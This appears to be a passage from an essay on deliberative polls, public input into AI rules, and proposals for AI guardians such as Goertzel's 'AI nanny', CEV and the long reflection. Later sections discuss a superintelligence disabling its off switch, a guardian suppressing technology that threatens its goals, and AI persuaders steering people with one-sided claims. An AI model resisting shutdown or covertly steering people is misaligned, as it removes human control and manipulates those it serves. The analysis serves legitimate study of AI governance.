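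Deliberation doesn't always bring people's views closer. On the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy, the gap between the parties grew from 4.6 to 5.0 points on a ten-point scale. Even so, NORC's *America in One Room* reports that Democrats' feelings towards Republicans warmed by 13 points, and Republicans' feelings towards Democrats by 14.

In the newest deliberative poll on AI, held in November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India met online to discuss AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Six companies took part in the project, including Meta and Microsoft. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* says that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. During the deliberations, they became open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent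 completes it. They also preferred agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing. The published summary doesn't give the size of these shifts. A month earlier, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado had discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, housing and health care, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

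### What happened to the answers

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, tried to put public opinion directly into a model. About 1,000 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals, producing 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. According to *C3AI* (2025), researchers then selected statements by their votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as a list of principles, and trained a model on the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) records that four of the project's leaders did the rewriting.

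About half of the public's list overlapped with the one Anthropic had written for its own model. The public put more weight on balanced information and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's list was about as capable as a comparison model trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as a step towards more democratic alignment, but points out that the process is a kind of majority rule, since principles that most participants chose would govern everyone else. In practice the principles had little effect, because the model was for research and Anthropic chose to add only one principle from the exercise, about disability, to the constitution of Claude 3 in March 2024. The participants received no briefing and held no discussion, so the exercise recorded what they wanted at the time rather than what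 they would want if they knew more.

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a system for exchanging views named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. In groups of about five, British participants each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each participant would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings, as in an election, and showed the group the top statements. Participants then criticised the winner, and the system revised it.

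Across the experiments, which involved 5,734 people, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The machine predicted what people would accept, and they could then reject its statement if the prediction was wrong. But it did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false. The experiments did not change any law or product.

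OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the company's attempt to consult the public about its Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of at least five prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

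The 80% is weaker support for the rulebook than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that it had trained the reasoning model on human preference data, which may partly explain why the model agreed with people. People also judged single answers without considering wider effects. Someone may like a chatbot that writes persuasive political messages, for example, without thinking about a campaign that sends millions of them. OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and after an internal review the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals were what they had meant.

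Companies have also kept the final say since then. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, lists what participants in the November poll wanted but names no product that Meta changed as a result. Governments often keep the final say too. Brussels regularly brings together 45 randomly chosen citizens and 15 members of its parliament to propose policies, but Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026) explains that such proposals are often not binding. Leighninger's *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy* (2026) finds that excellent processes often produce thoughtful recommendations that nobody acts on.

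South Korea is an exception. In 2017 its government promised to respect the result of a deliberative poll on two half-built nuclear reactors. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned to scrap them, but 59.5% of the 471 participants wanted to finish them, and construction resumed.

### Who sets the question, and who is in the room?

Organisers can shape the outcome by choosing what participants read. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) defends deliberative polling as a standard for good influence, but accepts that experts have to select the material and that nobody can do so from a "view from nowhere". A committee drawn from opposing sides reduces the problem, because each side will notice if its best argument is missing, but the committee will still miss any argument that neither side has thought of.

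The agenda is harder to fix. The exercises on AI asked how chatbots and agents should behave, or how to regulate certain algorithms, but not whether companies should build superintelligence. A perfectly balanced briefing about agents doesn't help someone who would rather not have them. The best remedy is to let citizens choose some of the questions. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, and it chooses the topics that other randomly selected citizens then discuss.

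A few hundred people can represent millions statistically. With a random sample of 526, the usual margin of error is about 4 percentage points. After a discussion, though, members of the same group are likely to resemble one another. In Dallas the groups averaged 13 people. If opinions within a group had a correlation of 0.1, the sample would be equivalent to

$$\frac{526}{1+(13-1)\times 0.1}\approx 239$$

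independent people, and the margin would grow to about 6 points. That is still small compared with shifts of 30 or 40 points. Everyone in Dallas also heard the same experts, so one brilliant speaker could have moved the whole sample, and a larger sample would not help with that. Repeating the poll with new people would. In the late 1990s Fishkin and others ran eight deliberative polls for Texas electricity companies. On average, the share of customers willing to pay a little more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, which is better evidence than one weekend could provide.

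A representative sample still can't consent for people who weren't in it. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that asking citizens to accept such a group's conclusions means asking them to defer blindly to people who no longer think as they do. Hypothetical consent raises the same problem, except that it asks people to defer to an imagined, wiser version of themselves rather than to real strangers.

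The best reply is to have the deliberating group advise and then let everyone vote. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and the following year 66% of voters chose to lift the constitutional ban. Voters could read the assembly's reasons and were free to reject them. Most people will not read the reasons on complicated questions, but they can still vote no.

Most of the people powerful AI would affect live outside the countries that build it, and few of these exercises include them. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people, and all participants had to read English. There is no practical reason to leave everyone else out. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes a forum with about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South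 Africa and Turkey, and a control group of about 1,000. Stanford CDDRL also reports that an earlier forum on virtual worlds had more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries. In the five-country forum, however, each country deliberated separately, so a Nigerian who feared losing her job to an American system could not tell an American about it.

### Informed or merely persuaded?

A control group can show that a weekend of deliberation changed people's minds, but not that it did so by informing them, because clever propaganda would also change people's minds. More than 90% of participants in Dallas strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, although people may not notice skilful influence. A critic could also point out that on four of the five most divisive immigration proposals, both parties moved towards a more open policy. But Democrats also turned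 against an expensive proposal that most of them had favoured, which a left-wing briefing would not explain.

The danger is greater if an AI system provides the information. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. The AI systems moved people's ratings by 4.6 points more than these debaters did.

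The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Under those limits, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were inaccurate. An AI assistant at a deliberative poll could therefore steer participants without lying, by giving them three times as many arguments for one side.

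Most of the effect also wore off. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. An opinion that disappears within a year is a poor guide to what someone would want after long reflection. Deliberative polls should face the same test. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* describes a follow-up in which 463 participants and 710 members of the control group answered questions about the election campaign, Covid and how they planned to vote. Their answers can't show whether the Republicans' new views on refugees lasted.

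The researchers had told these AI systems to persuade people. Hewitt and colleagues instead asked 4,088 Americans to use leading models as discussion partners. The study covered six models and 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls, and the conversations lasted about ten minutes on average. People's average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, while a control group that chatted about travel showed no such pattern. This is encouraging because the models seem to have given people some of the same reasons they would hear from experts and from each other.

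But the AI conversations left the gap between Democrats and Republicans practically unchanged, whereas in the original polls it shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have flattered users more than human opponents would, though they did not test this. People who talk only to a chatbot also never have to explain themselves to someone their preferred policy would hurt.

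So AI can inform participants or steer them, depending largely on instructions they don't see. Some uses are safer than others. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes Stanford's online platform, where an automated moderator manages the queue and limits each speaker to 45 seconds. A moderator that only keeps time has little chance to argue, and an AI speaker under the same limit would lose most of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found. An AI that writes the briefing or answers questions needs closer checking. Organisers could publish its instructions, count the claims it makes for each side, and run some groups without AI.

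*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) uses a design that would help with the last of these. Before discussing a policy in groups of three, some participants reflected on it with an AI's help, some reflected without AI, and others watched an unrelated video. Comparing the 391 groups can separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reflection itself. Public authorities would need the skill to run such checks, and Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation.

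### From a weekend to a century

Coherent extrapolated volition concerns what people would want after far more learning than a weekend allows. On Yudkowsky's scale of distance, a deliberative poll tests short-distance claims and perhaps a few medium-distance ones. A poll can disprove the claim that the pension fund's members would keep the fund shut once they understood the forecast, but it can't show what they would want after thirty years of becoming, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "more the people we wished we were".

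Researchers can still use polls to test the AI systems that make such predictions. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reran the South Korean poll with AI agents built from survey respondents' records. In the real panel, support for finishing the reactors among people who had chosen a side was 57% at the start and 59% at the end. Initial support in the six simulated panels ranged from 29% to 89%, and after three rounds of debate all six had a majority for stopping construction. In another version of the debate, five of the six had a majority for finishing the reactors. If the government had relied on simulations, its decision could have depended on how the programmers set up the debate.

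A far more capable system might do better, and organisers could test this by having it submit sealed predictions before each poll. Failure would be a strong reason not to trust its account of what humanity would eventually want. Success would be a weaker reason to trust it, because a system might predict very well how people respond to a new fact about taxes and still be wrong about how they would change over decades as they acquired new friends, habits and ideals.

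Parallel polls could also measure how much the result depends on the order in which people learn things, as with the believer whose faith depended on which book she read first. Suppose ten random panels of 500 people study the same question, each hearing the arguments in a different order. Sampling alone would usually make their results differ from the average by about two percentage points, or somewhat more once people have influenced one another in groups. If the results instead ranged from 30% to 70%, there would be no single answer to what people would want if they knew more, even after just a weekend of deliberation. If the panels agreed, that would be good evidence for a short-distance volition, though small differences could still grow over a lifetime.

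In a longer experiment, some of the believers could actually spend the five years in study and others in a monastery, and then say whether they preferred clinics or shrines. That would test the AI system's forecast, but a democracy would still have to decide which group to listen to. Nobody can test a forecast of what humanity would want after a century of growth until the century has passed, and by then the people alive could answer for themselves.

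## Could an AI act as guardian until humanity has grown up?

Nobody can yet say what humanity would want after a century of growth, so some writers propose a protected period in which people can learn and argue without destroying themselves or making a choice they can't take back. In some versions, an AI system provides this protection. It would rule people only until they were ready to rule themselves, as colonial guardians claimed to do, and then give up power.

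### Three ways to buy time

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposes a system smarter than any person, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots. Its fixed goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods. It would also stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its ability to pursue them. The aim is to delay the Singularity, the point at which self-improving AI transforms the world faster than people can follow, until people know how to make it go well. The nanny would have to give up control within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is arbitrary.

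Goertzel thinks nobody can realistically halt technology, that it lets ever smaller and less skilled groups do ever more damage, and that people are losing the ability to monitor it. Nobody knows how to build an AI that stays friendly while making itself vastly smarter, but he expects a limited guardian to be much easier to build. According to *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagree because they think making such a guardian safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of friendly AI. If they are right, the guardian would arrive too late to give people more time to solve those problems.

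Coherent extrapolated volition, which would act on what humanity would want if it were wiser, could also give humanity time to mature. Yudkowsky guesses that such a system would give civilisation "emergency first aid" but would not do humanity's work for it or decide its future. It might change a few background facts of life, such as ageing, and otherwise leave people to run their own affairs. Samantha Atkins, one of his questioners, objected that this would be an alien "gift" to fix what humanity could not, and asked why humanity should not improve itself instead. Yudkowsky replied that people would have built the system for this purpose, so humanity would still be solving its own problems. But a nation that invited a foreign power to govern it could say the same, and most people would have had no part in the decision to build the system.

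The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill describe a "long reflection" that would start with people instead of a machine. Humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction to almost nothing, then work out what is really valuable, and only after that take irreversible steps such as settling other star systems. *Long reflection* lists suggested lengths from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces interviews in which MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. AI systems would supply arguments, but people would judge them, at least at first. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to find out what is right "and then do that".

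| | AI Nanny | CEV as a breathing space | Long reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds power | The AI system | The AI system, acting on its estimate of people's wiser wishes | Unspecified, but people make the moral judgements |
| What people may not do meanwhile | Develop technology that threatens the system's goals | Whatever their wiser selves would firmly reject | Fix values for good, settle the stars, or take other irreversible steps |
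| Who declares maturity | Nobody, because a date decides | The system | Nobody in particular |
| What ends the arrangement | Handover to a smarter AI within 200 years | A gradual switch to direct voting, or a replacement that people's wiser selves prefer | Enough agreement to act |

### Who decides that humanity is ready?

The great merit of a fixed date is that the guardian can't stay in power by reporting that its ward is still unready. The legal age of adulthood is crude, since some people are sensible at fifteen and others aren't at thirty, but it likewise stops parents from extending their authority by saying their child is still immature.

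Goertzel gives up much of this merit. If 200 years pass and nobody has learned how to launch a safe Singularity, he says one obvious possibility is to start the nanny again. If the chance of a restart were 90% at the end of each term, the nanny would last ten terms on average, or 2,000 years. His later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), allows for a nanny that prevents the Singularity forever.

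The handover is also odd, because Goertzel's nanny must cede control of the world to "a more intelligent AI" rather than to humans. People would have had two centuries to decide what kind of successor they wanted, so they might be happy with it, but they would still have a guardian.

Under CEV, people would be ready to vote directly once their decisions closely matched the system's estimate of their wiser wishes. In the religious levy example, the system predicted that the believers would prefer clinics if they knew more, so they would not be ready to vote on the levy until they stopped wanting shrines. The system would be treating disagreement with its forecast as evidence of immaturity. If the forecast were mistaken, people could remain under guardianship for as long as they disagreed with it, even though they were right.

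The long reflection has no examiner, which avoids this problem but leaves unclear when the reflection should end. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge on an answer. If they did not, he would be more doubtful that a correct answer exists, and they might settle for a compromise in which part of the universe supports art and ordinary human flourishing and another part supports pure bliss. Someone would still have to decide how much agreement is enough. A single holdout could prolong the reflection forever if everyone had to agree, but under a bare majority rule 51% could decide for everyone how to use the universe.

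### The pets of a kind owner

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we're lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster however kind the owners were. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that you are not free if you can do as you like only because someone more powerful lets you.

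Pettit holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interfering party to track the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them.

Suppose the system that runs the pension fund pays every withdrawal promptly, but could refuse any of them and the members could do nothing about it. The system has not interfered with anyone, so it has not been paternalistic. On Pettit's account it still dominates the members, because they get their money only as long as it keeps paying.

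Sparrow argues that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. A defender might say that a friendly guardian's power would not be arbitrary, because it would interfere only in people's interests, but Sparrow replies that such power is compatible with people's freedom only if they could resist it. He says power must be "hostage to reason", which means that rulers have to listen to people and justify what they do in terms that people accept. If people are not convinced, there must also be a way to stop the rulers, and in the last resort citizens can overthrow a government.

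Goertzel's nanny meets about half of this standard. It must be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals, and it must avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about them in advance. But the nanny predicts what people would say instead of letting them vote, and if it predicts badly or ignores their objections, they have no way to stop it. If a strong majority means two thirds, it is also allowed to do things that 60% of people would oppose.

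Sparrow considers a humbler AI that would ask people what they want and then carry it out, as an executive carries out the decisions of a legislature. He finds some merit in this, because AI can be a useful tool for pursuing our own goals. But writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could outwit any attempt to limit its power, so it would follow our instructions only as long as it wanted to.

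Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test" of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects that people would try to please even a friendly superintelligence and worry about how it might react to their plans, as many employees already do with a boss. He concludes that if AI research might really produce a superintelligence, concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt the research.

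### Would a better guardian still be a master?

Some people fear that the nanny would become a tyrant. Goertzel replies that power corrupts human beings, not intelligent systems in general, and that an AI designed to keep its goals would have no reason to turn greedy. Sparrow's objection applies even to a machine guaranteed never to want to harm us. He admits that this case tests the limits of republican ideas of liberty, but he still thinks the machine would dominate us as long as it could harm us if it ever wanted to.

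In his view, a machine would preserve people's freedom if it could not act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives would also be risky, because its idea of our interests could never change and might differ from our own.

Sparrow's standard may be too strict. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that a large enough group of your fellow citizens could always band together against you, so on Pettit's definition nobody is ever free. The best reply is probably that domination comes in degrees. Your neighbours would have to organise and might fail, whereas a single system that controlled the robots would not need anybody's help. People would certainly be safer if that system reliably lacked bad motives, but they would have to take the builders'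 word for it, and Sparrow objects to depending on someone else's good character.

A working off switch is a more promising reply. Sparrow does not discuss one in detail, but his account implies that a switch in the public's hands could help, because it would check an AI as the power to overthrow a government checks politicians. He doubts, however, that a superintelligence would leave the switch working. Goertzel's design does little to resolve this doubt. He imagines someone finding a fatal flaw after the launch, with no way to undo the mistake, and his only answer is "Oops." He calls the nanny only mildly superhuman, but also suggests that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes, in which case it might not let humans control the switch.

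A corrigible guardian, which accepted correction and shutdown, would dominate people much less, provided that the right people controlled the off switch and could use it without disaster. If the guardian ran every hospital and was the only thing stopping terrorists from releasing engineered viruses, switching it off could kill millions. People would then be like a worker who is free to resign but would starve if he did. To keep the switch usable, they would have to maintain hospitals, police and laboratories that could manage without the guardian, which would make guardianship less efficient.

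Another reply is that people already live under powers they cannot control. Goertzel says that government is odious too, "but apparently necessary". Sparrow answers that laws in a well-ordered democracy do not dominate citizens, because citizens can challenge them and remove the people who make them. Many governments fall short of this standard, and companies fall further short. Nigerians cannot vote out the directors of an American AI company whose products might endanger them. Sparrow himself complains about technology companies' power over their users.

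Refusing a guardian would not leave everyone free, and an AI race might leave them much less free than they are now. But companies and governments compete with and restrain one another, and they sometimes lose power. A guardian strong enough to control all of them would end the race by removing those restraints. It therefore makes sense to first try laws, treaties and coordination of the kind AI leaders called for in September 2026, since voters can change them if they go wrong.

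If such efforts failed and the alternative was extinction, Sparrow's objection would not settle whether we should accept an AI guardian. He allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pet, though he insists on seeing this prospect as a "threat rather than promise". On this view, losing our freedom would be very bad, but something could outweigh it.

### What waiting would cost

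A pause works only if everybody keeps to it. Goertzel accepts that his AI nanny would need either unusual cooperation between the most powerful governments or a single party that installed it without asking everyone else. The long reflection, which sounds gentler, has a similar problem. If there is a 1% chance each century that some group gets past the controls and does something irreversible, the chance that nobody does so in 10,000 years is about 37%. To make a reflection of that length safe, the controls would have to be almost perfect, and so probably very intrusive.

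Economic growth makes a long reflection harder to sustain. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, note that an economy growing at 3% a year would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years. They doubt that people could spend those two centuries preparing for radical change unless something held the change back, and ask whether this would require bans on developing AI and colonising space. MacAskill could answer that he wants to postpone only irreversible choices, not growth. But growth also puts powerful technology within reach of more people, so someone would have to monitor more people.

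*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* asks whether humanity has any way of reaching a period of long reflection. If getting there takes a world government, people would have to create one before they had done the reflecting, and it might be as hard to undo as any decision they had hoped to think through first. The economist Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, calls the proposal "spectacularly bad". Another common complaint is that the period would be one of stagnation, as the title of *The long reflection as the great stagnation* suggests.

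MacAskill does not think humanity would lose much from a long delay, because civilisation might last for billions of years. If it lasts for one billion, 10,000 years of reflection would be like seven hours in an eighty-year life. This is a good answer if we measure the delay against the lifespan of a civilisation. But about 60 million people die every year, and a delay in life-saving technology would not be small for those who die before it arrives.

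How many people die because of a delay depends on what the guardian blocks. Goertzel's nanny is supposed to abolish involuntary death straight away, so if people found a safe route to the Singularity after only 20 years, he thinks they could enjoy themselves for the remaining 180 years of the delay. A CEV system might also end ageing early. The objection that delay leads to deaths is strongest against a pause that begins before anyone has such a system, because the pause could hold back medical research along with dangerous AI.

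Waiting also favours some people's values over others'. MacAskill observes that Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. If the Greeks had kept their institutions until their philosophers agreed, the slaves would have stayed enslaved in the meantime. MacAskill wants to fix particularly bad problems such as poverty along the way, but his proposal would allow freeing slaves without requiring it. The people who held power at the start would also have a large say in which problems were urgent.

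He wants to commit in advance only to things that seem good on any moral view, such as intelligence, knowledge and empathy. Even this list may not be neutral, because believers who think prayer is the way to see clearly might reasonably object that it leaves prayer out.

### When temporary power becomes permanent

Lock-in means that early choices about values or power can no longer be undone. In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve an institution's values almost indefinitely. Engineers can copy a program exactly and check the copies for changes, whereas people forget, die and change their minds. Goldstein and Salib reply that this argument requires a single institution with "uncontested military and economic dominance", and that no such institution has ever existed. They see elections, separated powers and individual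 rights as the best protection against lock-in, because these stop any one body from becoming dominant.

The historical record is not very reassuring on its own, since no institution has had advanced AI before. The risk of lock-in counts heavily against a nanny AI. Its designers would deliberately create the dominant institution that makes lock-in possible, strongly inhibit it from changing its goals, and rely on one of those goals to make it give up power.

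A deadline binds a ruler only if someone else can enforce it. The Roman republic gave dictators emergency powers for six months at most, and for about three centuries the dictators generally gave them up. But Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, both backed by armies that nobody in Rome could resist.

CEV could also make a temporary arrangement permanent. Yudkowsky expects the system's successor to have a bill of rights, which might bind every later system "even if we change our minds later". Most people would welcome a permanent ban on torture, but a right included by mistake would be just as permanent.

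A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much the risk of lock-in matters. Suppose humanity is considering an irreversible step that has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100. Taking it now is worth 20 on average. If people wait until they know the answer, they will take the step only when it is good, so waiting is worth 60. But suppose there is a probability *q* that the guardian never lets them decide, and that this outcome is worth −50. Waiting is then better only if

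$$60(1-q)-50q>20$$

which means that *q* must be below about 36%. A person who thinks a guardian would probably keep its power should therefore refuse it, even if she is sure that humanity would learn a great deal by waiting.

The figure of 60 also depends on the assumption that the people who end up deciding will have reflected well. In an essay that MichaelA quotes, Lukas Gloor argues that if careful and open-minded altruists control the future, most of the bad futures will already have been avoided. He worries more about things going wrong by accident before such people are in charge. This is a reason to work on preventing particular disasters now rather than assume that a wiser generation will get the chance.

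Refusing a guardian does not rule out lock-in either. Goldstein and Salib discuss a 2025 argument by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues that AI could gradually disempower humanity, even if nobody seizes control, as economies and governments come to depend less on human work. Goldstein and Salib think voters would respond with taxes and redistribution, and that people would keep their influence as customers and as owners of AI. That seems plausible where elections work well, but it is much less reassuring for people who can't vote out their governments.

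### Is blocking less paternalistic than steering?

A guardian that blocks only irreversible acts seems less paternalistic than one that chooses people's future. Mill's walker can still go anywhere else if the unsafe bridge is closed, but he has no choice left if someone marches him to a particular town. Many blocks are not paternalistic, because they mainly protect other people, as when a guardian stops one laboratory from releasing a superintelligence. Blocking becomes paternalistic when nearly everyone wants to go ahead and the guardian stops them for their own good.

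In practice, it is hard to keep options open only by blocking bad choices. In a 2026 essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill recommends aiming for what he calls "viatopia", a stage from which society is well placed to reach a nearly ideal future, even though nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He gives the analogy of a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. But schools tell teenagers what to do for most of the day, as well as blocking bad choices. *Why viatopia is important* quotes his description of a society where many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions by "thoughtful, reflective processes". Someone would have to build such a society, and people who preferred tradition or quick decisions might feel steered.

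To show where this could lead, Goldstein and Salib imagine that a small group with good morals could seize power and end democracy, with a 20% chance of producing a society half as good as the best possible future. Keeping markets and democracy would certainly produce one 45% as good. Seizing power is worth only 10% on average, but it offers the only chance of reaching the halfway mark, MacAskill's formal threshold for viatopia. Goldstein and Salib are not sure which option his view recommends. Their example shows why it is dangerous to treat a good destination as a reason for taking power. It doesn't show that MacAskill would favour a coup, and he has proposed measures to prevent coups.

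Someone must also decide which acts count as irreversible. Sending self-copying probes to other galaxies clearly does, but so does having a child or letting a language die out, and hardly anyone wants a guardian to supervise those. A short list of banned acts, agreed in advance, would leave the guardian less discretion than a general power to stop whatever it considers irreversible. Goertzel's nanny has something closer to the general power, because it is allowed to suppress any technology, possibly including an improved off switch, that threatens its ability to carry out its goals.

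By Pettit's test, a guardian that almost never blocks anything can still dominate people, because the test concerns what it could do. Limiting its powers would therefore help more than having it use them rarely. For example, an international inspectorate might have the power to shut down the largest data centres, but no robots and no power over anything else. National parliaments would have to renew its budget every year. It could block one kind of dangerous act, and the parliaments could abolish it. A determined government might evade it, and Goertzel would expect it to be too slow, as he thinks regulators usually are. For people who expect a dangerous superintelligence within a few years, that is a serious weakness.

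AI systems could also help people reflect without governing them. Goldstein and Salib imagine one that does millions of years' worth of human reflection in an hour and reaches conclusions that most people reject. Society could force everyone to obey those conclusions, or it could let the system defend them in public with no special power to carry them out. Goldstein and Salib prefer public argument, but wonder whether the system would convince anyone. It may be more persuasive than they expect, since AI systems were already more persuasive than champion debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. An adviser that could talk people into almost anything would also be steering them, so people would need to limit how it argues as well as what it controls.
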